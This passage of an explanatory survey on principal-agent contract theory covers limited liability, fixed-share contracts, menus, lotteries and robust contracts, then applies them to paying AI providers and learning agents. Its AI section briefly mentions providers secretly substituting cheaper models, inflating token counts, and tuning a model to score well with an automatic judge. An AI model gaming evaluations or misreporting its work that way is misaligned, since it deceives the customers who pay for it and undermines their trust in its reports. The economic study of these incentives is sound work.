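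The principal's own loss has the same limit. In *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* (2010), an earlier version of the work, Balmaceda and colleagues prove that if welfare rises with effort, she could earn at most n times as much without the floor. In the table, she would earn 3.7 instead of 1.

They also consider a minimum wage. The bound of n survives if the wage is no higher than the lowest reward, and it falls if the lowest reward exceeds the wage by some margin g. If D is the largest difference in welfare between actions, the bound becomes

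(nD + (n − 1)g)/(D + (n − 1)g)

For example, with three actions, D = 4 and g = 1, the bound is 2.33 instead of 3. If the minimum wage is higher than the lowest reward, there is no bound, because the principal may prefer to hire nobody. In the running example, a minimum wage of 4 would lead the principal to hire nobody, and the whole welfare of 4 would be lost.

The welfare loss can stay bounded as the number of actions grows. Suppose the agent has N identical and independent tasks and can work hard or not on each, which gives him N + 1 levels of effort. The principal's best contract induces hard work either on every task or on none, and it pays any bonus only if every task succeeds. Balmaceda and colleagues show that the welfare ratio is then always less than 2. It is at most 2 − (p_l/p_h)^N, where p_h and p_l are the chances of success on a task with and without hard work.

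These worst-case limits do not estimate what limited liability costs in actual jobs. Balmaceda and colleagues also acknowledge that their optimal contract is implausible when outcomes form a continuous range, because it would pay an infinite bonus for an outcome with probability zero.

### What a fixed share recovers

A linear contract, though very simple, can earn the principal much of what the best contract would. It pays the agent a fixed share α of the reward, so t_j = αr_j. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 7, the designer's expected utility is 0 from idling, 4α − 1 from a routine job and 6α − 2 from a careful one. He chooses the routine job once α reaches 1/4 and the careful job once it reaches 1/2.

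The owner should pick one of these two thresholds, because a larger share would cost her more for the same job. A share of 1/4 leaves her three-quarters of 4, and a share of 1/2 leaves her half of 6, so she gets 3 either way, compared with 3.5 from (0, 0, 3). The share of 1/2 costs her more than (0, 0, 3) because it pays 0.5 for the middle outcome, which is evidence of routine work. The payment for the best outcome must then rise to 3.5 to keep the gap between the two payments at 3.

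The two shares are equally good for the owner, but the designer gains 0 from a share of 1/4 and 1 from a share of 1/2. If the highest reward were slightly below 7, the owner would strictly prefer the smaller share and the routine job. Limiting her to a fixed share thus widens the range of highest rewards at which she asks for too little, from 4 to 5.5 without the limit to 4 to 7 with it. At a highest reward of 6, the best contract gets a careful job and welfare of 3.17, while the best fixed share gets a routine job and welfare of 2.5. At 5, a share of 1/3 gets the routine job for an expected payment of 1, so the owner loses nothing by using a fixed share.

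In their 2018 paper, Dütting and colleagues prove that with n actions, the best fixed share always earns the principal at least 1/n of the highest welfare, and so at least 1/n of what any other contract could earn her. Their argument goes up the list of actions that some share can induce, in order of expected reward. Let α_i be the smallest share that induces action i. At that share the agent is indifferent between i and the action before it. The whole difference in welfare between them therefore goes to the principal, and since her profit from the earlier action is not negative,

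W_i − W_(i−1) ≤ (1 − α_i)R_i

The right side is the principal's profit from action i under a fixed share, so it is at most her profit under the best fixed share. The welfare of the lowest action is at most its reward. Adding this bound to the inequalities for the other actions shows that the highest welfare is at most n times her profit under the best fixed share.

This proof makes no assumption about likelihood ratios or returns to effort, so it also gives the bound of n on the welfare loss without the conditions that Balmaceda and colleagues impose. The bound holds because the best contract of any form earns the principal at least as much as the best fixed share, and welfare is at least as large as her profit. Those extra conditions add the finer bounds in terms of probabilities.

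The four actions in the table above also give the worst case for fixed shares if each action leads with certainty to its own outcome, worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The expected rewards and costs stay the same. The shares that induce the actions are 0, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the principal earns 1 from each. But because the outcome now reveals the action, she can pay 996.3 for an outcome of 1,000 and nothing for any other, and keep 3.7. In general, Dütting and colleagues set R_i = 1/ε^(i−1) and choose costs that make the welfare of action i equal to i − ε(i − 1). As ε approaches zero, the principal's profit from the best contract approaches n times her profit from the best fixed share.

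Such cases need rewards and costs that differ enormously, and the paper bounds the ratio when they differ less. If every expected reward is at least 1 and less than H, the range can be divided into doubling brackets, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on. The best contract then earns at most 2K times as much as the best fixed share, where K is the number of brackets that contain an action. The proof counts actions with expected rewards within a factor of two of each other as one action, which introduces the 2 in the bound. For a salesperson with a thousand levels of effort and expected sales between 1 and 8, there would be three brackets, so the ratio would be at most 6 instead of 1,000. The corresponding bound for costs is 4L, where L is the number of doubling brackets that contain a cost.

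A fixed share can therefore do very badly only if there are many actions and both the rewards and the costs vary widely. Dütting and colleagues think few popular versions of the model have all three features. The ratio can be arbitrarily large even with only three outcomes.

Balmaceda and colleagues find the same worst-case welfare ratio of n when the principal must use a linear contract, which they define as a share plus an optional base payment. The base payment matters when even the worst outcome is worth something. Dütting and colleagues give an example where idling earns the principal 1 and work, which costs the agent 4/3, earns her 3. With a pure share, she must give the agent at least 2/3 to make him work, which leaves her at most 1, the amount she gets if he idles. If she instead pays him two-thirds of only the amount above 1, he still works and she keeps 5/3, which is all of the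 welfare.

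## When the recommended action must be stated, or cannot be

The principal can leave her recommendation implicit if she and the agent can both work out which action a payment vector will lead to. If only the agent knows his costs, she can't tell from the payments alone what he will do. If he has actions she doesn't know about, she may not even be able to name the one he will take.

### A private cost of effort

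In *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*, the agent's report of his cost determines both the recommended action and the payment vector. The paper's example has four actions, which can stand for jobs of different sizes:

| Job | Units of effort | Reward 0 | Reward 10 | Reward 30 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 20 |
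| Heavy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

A unit of effort costs the agent either 1 or 4, with equal probability. If he reports 1, the contract recommends the heavy job and pays (0, 0, 14). If he reports 4, it recommends the light job and pays (0, 4, 0).

The low-cost agent gets 14 − 10 = 4 by reporting honestly. If he reported 4 and did the light job, he would get 4 − 1 = 3. The high-cost agent gets 4 − 4 = 0, and he cannot do better by reporting 1, because any job under those payments would cost him more than it paid. The principal keeps 16 from the low-cost agent and 6 from the high-cost one, or 11 on average, which is the most she can earn with any pair of payment vectors.

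A payment vector no longer determines the action by itself. Under (0, 0, 14), the low-cost agent does the heavy job, but the high-cost agent would do nothing. The principal therefore has to plan an action for each type, though she still need not announce it. She could post both payment vectors and let the agent choose, and with favourable tie-breaking he would pick the vector and job she planned for his type. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines a menu of contracts as a list of payment vectors with no actions in it.

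### A job that the two types cannot share

If the principal knew the agent's cost, she would ask for the medium job from either type. She could pay the low-cost agent (0, 1, 5), which costs her 3 on average and leaves her 17, and the high-cost agent (0, 4, 20), which costs her 12 and leaves her 8. Her average profit would be 12.5. But when the cost is private, no contract leads both types to do the medium job.

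The low-cost agent prefers the medium job to the other two if the gap between the payments for rewards of 30 and 10 is between 4 and 14, while the high-cost agent needs a gap between 16 and 56. These ranges don't overlap, so the principal has to use two payment vectors. Both must pay the same expected amount T for the medium job, since otherwise both types would report whichever cost paid more. The high-cost agent's vector has a gap of at least 16, so it pays at least T + 8 for a reward of 30. The low-cost agent can report a cost of 4, do the heavy job and get at least T + 8 − 10 = T − 2, which is more than the T − 3 he gets from reporting honestly and doing the medium job.

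To gain, he has to lie and disobey at once. If he lied but did the medium job, he would get the same T − 3, and if he reported honestly, the payments would give him no reason to disobey. Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, call this a double deviation. Because of it, the principal cannot check honesty and obedience separately. Their solution is a contract that also recommends actions to agents who have lied, with one action for every combination of true and reported type. Here it would tell an agent whose cost is 1 but who has reported 4 to do the heavy job. The principal then has to make sure that this agent would rather report his true cost.

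Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen prove that any plan for the types is possible unless the types could together produce the same outcomes under each report at a lower total cost. Suppose each type reports 1 half the time and 4 half the time, the low-cost agent always does the heavy job, and the high-cost agent always does the light one. Each report then leads to rewards of 10 and 30 equally often, just as the medium job would. The two types' costs add up to 10 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 14, compared with 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 15 if both do the medium job. Their total expected pay is the same, so at least one of them is better off than if both did the medium job.

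The test implies that a type with a lower cost must do at least as much work as one with a higher cost. Otherwise, the two could reduce their combined effort cost by swapping reports and jobs. Myerson showed in 1981 that this monotonicity condition is also sufficient in auctions and procurement without hidden actions. Assigning the medium job to both types satisfies the condition but still fails, because the principal cannot enforce the job.

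With only one possible cost, the contract is again a standard one, and the test becomes the usual condition that no mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower cost.

### What private costs do to the plan

When the agent's cost of effort can take many values, the principal asks for less work than is efficient. Suppose the cost of a unit of effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen prove that for such uniform distributions, if the highest-cost agent is not worth hiring, the principal does best by choosing jobs as if each unit of effort cost twice as much as it does.

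| Job | Efficient if the cost is | Principal asks for it if the cost is |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | below 1.43 | below 0.71 |
| Medium | 1.43 to 5 | 0.71 to 2.5 |
| Light | 5 to 10 | 2.5 to 5 |
| None | above 10 | above 5 |

The principal limits the work she asks of each type of agent because asking more of one type raises the rent of every lower-cost type, who could pretend to be that type. Whether the same approach works for other distributions was left open. When the number of actions is fixed, an algorithm can still find the best contract in polynomial time by trying every monotone plan.

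### One payment vector for every type

A menu can be worse for the principal than a single contract. In *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2021) allow the agent any private information about his costs and the outcomes of his actions. Both parties are risk-neutral, and payments cannot be negative. They prove that offering all types the same payment vector is optimal under a condition they call multiplicative separability, which requires that effort always shift probability between the outcomes in the same proportions, whatever the agent's type. The condition always holds when there are only two outcomes.

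Suppose a project earns 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the principal is equally likely to meet a skilled or an unskilled agent.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the skilled agent | Cost to the unskilled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.7 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the principal offers a choice between a contract that pays 5 only for success and a safer one that pays 1.1 for failure and 2.1 for success. The skilled agent takes the first contract and exerts high effort. The unskilled agent takes the second, exerts low effort and expects 1.3, which leaves the principal 0.7.

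The principal earns more if she withdraws the safer contract. The unskilled agent then accepts the other one, since it cannot make him worse off than refusing. If he still made a low effort, his expected pay would fall from 1.3 to 1. Expected pay for the same effort must fall in any such case, because a risk-neutral agent had already chosen the contract that paid him most for that effort. But the larger bonus also leads him to make a medium effort. This raises his chance of success by 0.2, and each success brings the principal 10 − 5 = 5, so she gains another 1. Her profit from him rises to 2, and her average profit rises from 2.1 to 2.75, the most that any menu of payment vectors could earn her.

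The single payment vector implicitly recommends high effort to the skilled agent and medium effort to the unskilled one. In general, the action recommended to each type is the one he likes best under the common payments, with ties broken in the principal's favour. The principal knows which action is recommended to each type, but not which type she has hired.

Limited liability is essential to this argument. Without a floor on payments, the principal could hold some type to his outside option, and that type would leave if she withdrew his contract. Hidden action matters too, as Gottlieb and Moreira show with a two-outcome example in which the principal would offer different contracts if she could observe effort.

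When separability fails, a menu may be better than a single payment vector. In the example with light and heavy jobs, more work shifts probability from a reward of 10 to a reward of 30, but idling shifts it to a reward of 0. The best single payment vector is (0, 4, 8), which earns the principal 10, compared with 11 from the menu. Under that vector, the low-cost agent does only the medium job.

A simple version of an example by Gottlieb and Moreira has two types of agent. If either type idles, the worst, middle and best outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Working costs either type 1/2 and shifts a probability of 1/4 from the worst outcome to the middle one for one type and to the best one for the other. The principal can offer each type a payment of 2 for the outcome his work makes more likely, at an expected cost of 1. A single payment vector for both types would have to pay 2 for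 both the middle and best outcomes, at an expected cost of 1.5.

Separability is a strong assumption, but the result typically still holds under small departures from it. Gottlieb and Moreira suggest that the result may help explain why menus are rare in actual procurement despite being central to the theory.

### Menus with a lottery

The principal gains nothing by choosing payments at random when the agent has one known type, but she may when his type is private. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, a 2022 paper, lets her offer a menu of lotteries over payment vectors. The agent picks a lottery, sees which vector it produces, and then chooses his action.

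An example in the appendix to *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* shows how this can help. The jobs are the same as before, but the rewards are now 0, 20 and 35, and the possible costs are 1 and 3. The principal pays the high-cost agent (0, 3, 0) for the light job. The low-cost agent could gain 2 by claiming that contract, so the principal has to leave him a gain of at least 2.

With fixed payments, the principal does best to ask the agent for the medium job at an expected payment of 5, which leaves her 22.5. The heavy job would raise welfare by 0.5, but it requires a payment of 14 for the best outcome, which would give the agent a gain of 4 instead of 2. She therefore tosses a coin. On heads she pays (0, 0, 14) and he does the heavy job for a gain of 4, and on tails she pays (0, 1, 5) and he does the medium job for a gain of 0. His expected gain is the required 2, and she gets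 the more efficient job half the time. Her overall profit rises from 19.75 to 19.875.

This gain is tiny, but Guruganesh and colleagues construct cases with much larger gains. With three types and n actions, the best menu of fixed payment vectors can improve on the best single vector's profit by a factor that grows in proportion to n. Lotteries can improve on fixed menus by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of types. They can also help when every contract must pay a fixed share of the reward. A menu of shares without lotteries is no better than a single share, because every agent takes the largest. A lottery over shares appeals most to an agent who would change his effort a lot depending on the draw, so it can separate types that a plain menu cannot.

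The best lottery menu may include shares above one, at which the principal is certain to lose money. But if each type chooses only between working and not working, lotteries over shares improve on a single share by at most a constant factor. Lotteries also have a computational advantage, since efficient algorithms can find the best menu of lotteries, while finding the best single payment vector or the best fixed menu is computationally hard.

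### Actions the principal does not know

A principal who doesn't know the agent's type can still list what each type would do, but the principal in Carroll's 2015 model cannot make such a list because she knows only some of the agent's possible actions. She has no probabilities for the others, so she judges each contract by its lowest expected profit across all the sets of actions the agent might have.

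Suppose the website owner knows of the three jobs in the running example, but the designer may have other options. Under (0, 0, 3), the best of the three jobs gives him an expected payoff of 0.5. If he also has a free template that earns her 7 with probability slightly above one in six and nothing otherwise, he would use it, and her expected profit would fall from 3.5 to about 0.67.

In the three outcomes, the owner keeps 0, 1 and 4 while the designer gets 0, 0 and 3, so she always keeps at least 4/3 of what he gets. He never takes an action that pays him less than 0.5 on average, so her expected payoff cannot fall below 4/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67.

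Now suppose she raises the payment for the middle outcome from 0 to 3/7. He then gets a fixed share of 3/7, so she keeps exactly 4/3 of his pay after every outcome. The routine job now gives him 4 × 3/7 − 1 = 0.71, so she can count on 4/3 × 0.71 = 0.95, which is more than she was guaranteed before she raised his pay.

Carroll's proof does the same for any contract that guarantees the principal a positive profit, except the contract that pays nothing. Let V be the most the agent can get from the actions the principal knows.

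1. There are numbers κ and λ > 0 such that r_j − t_j ≥ κ + λt_j for every outcome j, and her guarantee is exactly κ + λV. They describe a straight line that touches the graph of the contract from above, at the point that determines her worst case.
2. She raises each payment until the inequality holds with equality. Pay is now a fixed share of the reward plus a constant.
3. No payment has fallen, so V is at least as high as before, and so is her guarantee.
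4. She drops the constant, which did not affect the agent's choice of action. Pay is now a fixed share of the reward, and her guarantee is at least as high as under the original contract.

To find the best share, she considers each known action in turn. If its expected reward is R and its cost is c, a share α guarantees her at least (1 − α)(R − c/α). This is highest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². The highest guarantee is 1 for the routine job and 1.07 for the careful job, so she offers the careful job's share, 58 percent.

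The careful job determines the share, but the owner cannot expect the designer to do it. In the worst case, the designer has a free action with an expected reward of about 2.5 instead of 6. Carroll still assumes favourable tie-breaking. He interprets it either as a recommended action that depends on what the agent can do, or as the blanket recommendation to "break ties in favor of the principal".

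Carroll shows that a fixed share remains optimal even if such productive actions are not free, provided that the owner knows a minimum cost for each level of expected reward and that this minimum is a convex function. The result also holds if the agent has at most one unknown action, but that action must be able to take almost any form. If the owner knew that it closely resembled the known ones, a fixed share might no longer be best. The model also does not suit cases where the agent could steal the whole output, because no contract would then guarantee the owner anything.

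*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) reaches a similar result when the principal only partly knows how outcomes depend on the agent's effort. For any contract, some linear contract has a worst case at least as good.

### Drawing the share at random

Carroll noticed that the principal might improve her guarantee by choosing the contract at random, but left open which lottery is best. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) solve this problem in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. In their model, the principal draws a contract and shows it to the agent before he acts. They prove that she can replace each contract in a finite lottery with one that pays the agent a fixed share of output, keeping the probabilities the same, without lowering her guarantee.

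The best lottery draws a share between zero and some maximum α*. Let e(α) be the expected reward from the action the agent takes at share α, and let U(α) be the most he could get at that share from the actions the principal knows.

A small rise in the share increases the agent's utility at the rate e(α). The sum (strictly, the integral) of e(α) from zero to α* is therefore at least U(α*), so the unknown actions cannot keep the reward low at every share. The principal's profit at share α is (1 − α)e(α). If she makes each share likely in proportion to 1/(1 − α), the factor 1 − α cancels, and her expected profit is at least

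U(α*)/(−ln(1 − α*))

In the running example, the lottery's guarantee is highest when the maximum share is about 0.70, where it equals 2.17/1.19 = 1.83. This is about 70 percent more than the owner's guarantee of 1.07 without the lottery. The share she draws exceeds the best fixed contract's share of 0.58 only about 28 percent of the time. Kambhampati and colleagues also construct a set of actions against which no contract earns her more than 1.83, so no lottery has a better guarantee.

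Against that set of actions, every share in the lottery brings her the same profit, so she has no reason to ignore the draw. A menu of fixed contracts was already known not to improve on the guarantee of a single one. Kambhampati and colleagues show that a menu of lotteries does not improve on the best single lottery either, which settles a question Carroll had left open.

The best lottery can guarantee arbitrarily many times as much as the best fixed share, but mainly when there is little to gain. If the only known action has an expected reward of 1 and costs 0.81, the best fixed share guarantees 0.01 and the best lottery guarantees 0.047. As the cost approaches 1, the ratio of the lottery's guarantee to the fixed share's grows without limit, while both guarantees shrink to zero.

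A lottery helps only if the agent's possible actions do not depend on the draw. This assumption is reasonable if those actions reflect his skills or the available technology. If the principal instead fears the worst set of actions for whichever share she draws, the lottery does not help, and she should offer the best fixed share.

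## Contracts for language models and learning agents

Companies that buy work from AI systems usually pay a subscription or a price per token, which is a word or part of a word that the system produces. In their 2026 survey, Dütting and colleagues describe a brand that uses an AI agent to write content for a marketing campaign, and suggest that the brand could instead pay based on results such as profit or audience engagement. Like the website owner, the brand sees the result but not the work behind it.

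Researchers have worked out several cases of this kind since 2024. The payment floor is zero in all of them.

| Task | Principal | Agent | Hidden action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing content | Brand | AI agent | How it produces the content | Profit or engagement |
| Generated text | Customer | AI provider | Which model writes the text | Quality score |
| Answers to test questions | Customer | Specialist AI service | Which model it runs, and for how long | Share of correct answers |
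| Project in stages | Learning program | Learning program | Effort at each stage | Good or bad result at each stage |
| Collecting coins | Learning program | Two learning programs | None, since the principal sees every move | The agents' joint move |

### Paying for generated text

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, consider a healthcare company that pays a fixed price per token for summaries of medical notes and wants the provider's most advanced language model to write them. If a cheaper model writes summaries of about the same length, the provider can send it some of the requests, earn the same and spend less. The company may notice a poor summary, but that doesn't prove the provider switched models, because even the best model sometimes writes one. Per-token pay therefore has the same flaw as the flat fee that led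 the designer to do nothing.

Charging by the token also gives the provider an incentive to misreport how it divided the text into tokens, because reporting more tokens earns it more for the same text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) analyses this incentive with a principal-agent model.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen propose that the customer score each response and pay according to the score. Automatic tests can score code, and another language model can score ordinary text. In practice only the provider knows its costs, so the customer cannot use the linear program that would give the cheapest payments for the best model. The customer is assumed to know how often each model earns each score, and an upper limit b on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. A cost-robust contract makes the best model the provider's most profitable choice for all costs within this limit.

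The cheapest contract of this kind is a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. The test uses the score to judge whether the best model wrote the text, and the provider gets the money if the text passes. Let TP be the probability that the best model's text passes, and FP the highest such probability for any other model. The lowest expected payment is

b/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the smallest ratio FP/TP that any test achieves. With one alternative and a known cost difference, this is the earlier rule of paying for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio.

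In the website example, the owner has to pay more if she doesn't know the designer's costs. Suppose she knows only that a careful job costs the designer at most 2 more than idling. Her best test is whether the site earns 7, which happens with probability 5/6 after a careful job and 1/2 after a routine one. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.6, so she has to pay 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 on average, or 6 each time the site earns 7. That is twice the 3 she had to pay each time when she knew the costs, because the routine job might now cost the designer nothing, as far as she knows.

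Saig and colleagues calculated contracts from benchmark results for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and CodeLlama, without involving any provider. They estimated costs from energy use and required the contracts to make the largest version the most profitable one to run.

On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the exact costs raised the necessary payment by 14.9 and 14.7 percent. The easier set required the higher payment because the models' pass rates were closer together on it, so a pass was weaker evidence that the largest model had written the code.

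For conversation, they used 80 prompts from a benchmark called MT-Bench, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 1 to 10, and required that pay never fall as the score rose. The lowest expected payment was $4.19 per million tokens with known costs and $4.82 without, an increase of 15 percent. This contract pays only for the highest-quality answers, which might put off a provider that dislikes risk. A customer who wants to limit the largest possible payment should instead pay nothing for the worst answers, a base rate for most, and a bonus for the best. Not knowing the costs raises that largest payment from $6.16 to $6.63. (The paper gives this increase as 1.7 percent, but the two amounts differ by nearly 8 percent.)

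These figures describe models that are now several generations old. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts vary much more than those in the benchmarks.

### When checking the work is expensive

Evaluating text carefully can cost more than producing it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that let the customer see a rough, free signal before deciding whether to pay for a closer inspection.

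The cost of inspection can wipe out the customer's profit. In one example, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The free signal carries no information about the quality of the work, but an inspection costing 1 reveals it fully. To get good work, the customer has to spend 1 on inspection and 1 on pay, which leaves it no profit. In the standard model, paying the provider a fixed share of the reward would leave the customer some profit.

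Random inspection seems to solve this problem, but it leaves the customer with no optimal contract. Suppose the customer inspects with probability p and pays 1/p if it finds good work. The provider still expects 1, but the expected cost of inspection falls to p, so the customer keeps 1 − p. The customer can always do better by inspecting less often and promising more. This resembles Mirrlees's rare punishment, but with a huge reward instead of a huge penalty, so a floor on payments does not prevent it. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues restore an optimum by assuming either that the customer cannot commit to a probability of inspection or that the payment after an inspection cannot exceed the payment without one.

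Even without random inspection, computing the best contract is NP-hard in general, and so is getting within any constant factor of the best profit. The problem becomes tractable if the number of models is small, or if the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model.

The first experiment used 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark and three OpenAI models, of which GPT-4o was the most expensive. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. To inspect an answer, a person compared it with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the customer was assumed to gain $2 if the new answer was better. Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, inspects short answers, and pays $0.47 for those that win the comparison. This contract makes GPT-4o the provider's best choice and earns the customer $1.00 per answer,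 14 percent more than the best contract without this flexibility.

In the second experiment, models fixed software bugs, and the customer could run a few tests first and more later. When further tests were cheap, the best policy was to run them if the first tests all passed. When they cost more, it was better to run them if the first tests all failed, and when they cost more still, it was best not to run them at all.

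### Choosing a model and a token budget

Many recent models reason at length before they answer, so a provider can also save money by stopping them early. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a service that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens it uses. The customer pays it a share α of the value of its answers. If a model uses x tokens, its accuracy is

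M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. Each token costs c, in units of what a point of accuracy is worth to the customer.

The service stops generating tokens when its share of the reward from another token no longer covers that token's cost. The smallest share at which running the model is worthwhile is τ = c/(Mk). With a share of α, the service stops at an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α). If there is only one model, the customer's best share to offer is √τ. For example, if τ is 4 percent, the customer should offer 20 percent. The model then reaches 80 percent of its highest accuracy, compared with 96 percent if the service kept the whole reward.

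If the service can choose between a cheap model and a better but more expensive one, it may switch to the better model once its share passes some threshold. The customer has to decide whether the improvement is worth paying the larger share. No share will make the service switch unless the better model is also the efficient choice.

Sreenivas and Larson measured these accuracy curves for small, publicly available models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They then let a simple learning program choose the model and token budget by trial and error. The program typically switched models at shares within 10 to 15 percent of the predicted ones. For example, it switched between two Llama models on the mathematics questions at 0.409, compared with a predicted 0.367. A second program, acting as the customer, learned to offer a share close to the predicted optimum.

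Sreenivas and Larson asked a much stronger language model to make the service's decisions. It mostly picked the model that the theory predicted, but not the best number of tokens. The theory therefore fits a program built to maximise its pay better than it fits a language model told to do so.

### Contracts inside reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) adds a contract to every step of this process. The principal sees the current state of the environment and offers a payment for each outcome. The agent sees the offer and acts, and the outcome determines the next state. The agent's choice therefore affects both its immediate pay and the contracts it is offered later.

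Their algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. The principal starts with arbitrary contracts, such as paying nothing.
2. The agent learns its best response to them.
3. The principal learns which action to recommend in each state, and a linear program finds the cheapest payments that induce it.
4. The agent and the principal repeat steps 2 and 3 until the contracts stop changing.

If the interaction lasts T steps, the algorithm finishes in at most T + 1 rounds. The contracts for the last step settle first because nothing comes after them, then those for the step before, and so on. Without a fixed last step, the algorithm may cycle forever.

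The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan is best from every state onwards, so neither side can rely on empty threats. In the paper's illustration, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9, and success is worth about 1.56 to the principal. Paying 1 for success gives her an expected 0.5 per step, or 1 over two steps, and leaves the agent a rent of 0.1 per step. She could raise her total to about 1.06 by threatening to offer nothing at the second step if the first one fails, since the agent would then work partly to protect its later rent. But the threat is not credible, because after a failure she would do better to pay as usual.

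Ivanov and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated projects with 1,023 possible states, where costly effort led to the good outcome nine times in ten. They trained the principal together with a learning agent, then tested its contracts on an agent that always responded optimally. The principal earned about 2 percent less than the best possible payoff, although it recommended the right action in only about 90 percent of states. Its mistakes were probably in states that rarely occurred or where the choice mattered little.

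The second test was the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 from a coin of its own colour and 0.2 from one of the other colour, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal wants to maximise the agents' combined score while paying as little as possible. It sees their moves, so this is not a hidden-action problem. It makes its recommendations explicit and pays an agent only if it follows them.

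On a 7-by-7 grid, newly trained agents came close to the best combined score and followed the recommendations in 80 to 90 percent of states. The payments came to just over 30 percent of that score. When the principal instead spent the same amount by paying the agents a constant proportion of the score, they did much worse, because this overpaid them in some states and underpaid them in others.

### When the agent is nearly indifferent

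The cheapest contract usually leaves the agent indifferent between the recommended action and an alternative, so Ivanov and colleagues add small extra payments, which they call nudging, to guard against errors in the principal's estimates. If the principal's estimate of each action's value to the agent may be wrong by up to E, the recommended action should look better by at least 2E, because the estimate may be too high by E for that action and too low by E for the alternative.

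In the website example, an error of up to 0.05 requires a margin of 0.1. The owner must pay 3.3 instead of 3 for the best outcome, which raises her expected payment by 0.25. The margin costs her more than 0.1 because a routine job often produces the same outcome. In general, nudging costs more when the actions' outcomes overlap more.

The agents needed no extra payments to follow the recommendations on the 7 by 7 grid, but they did in a supposedly easier game on a 3 by 3 grid. Without those payments, the new agents in the smaller game fell short of the best combined score, and the learned contracts did no better than the constant proportion. The agents kept finding strategies that paid them 5 to 10 percent more than following the recommendations. Extra payments worth 10 percent of the combined score solved the problem and raised the share of recommendations the agents followed from about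 80 to about 90 percent. Ivanov and colleagues suspect the problem came from a simplification in the training, which assumed that each agent would either always follow the recommendations or always ignore them.

### Costs, motives and liability

Each application only partly relaxes the assumption that costs and probabilities are known. Sreenivas and Larson treat costs as known because their service runs public models. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen need only a limit on the costs, but the customer must still know how often each model earns each score. During training, the principal in Ivanov and colleagues' method uses the agent's own estimates of what its actions are worth, which an independent firm would be unlikely to share. Providers also replace their models often, so a customer would have to keep measuring them. A provider might also tune a cheap model to score well with an automatic judge,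 an action missing from the customer's list.

A provider is a company, so it is reasonable to assume that it wants to maximise its expected profit. It is less clear whether the AI system itself does. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note that an AI agent's response to incentives depends on how its developers trained it. Ivanov and colleagues' agents respond to payments because the payments are part of the reward used to train them.

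Some evidence suggests that language models respond to contracts even without such training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both principal and agent. The principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to ones based on trust, and more deliberation brought the models' behaviour closer to the theoretical equilibrium. But a simulated payment may not affect a model the way real income affects a company.

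In a commercial contract, the payment goes to the provider. It can reward the provider for choosing a good model, but it affects the model's behaviour only through how the provider trains or supervises the model. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen therefore treat the provider's interests as a separate complication.

This also weakens the case for a payment floor of zero. Unlike the designer, a large AI company has the money to refund its customers or compensate them for damage. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen justify the floor by saying that money flows only from the party who hires to the party who works, but this describes ordinary practice, not what the provider can afford. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) combines payment for outcomes with liability for defects in a three-party setting. If a provider owes more for a defect than it earns from the job, its net payment is negative. The customer's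 best contract then depends on how much the customer can recover from the provider, just as the owner's depended on the designer's savings.
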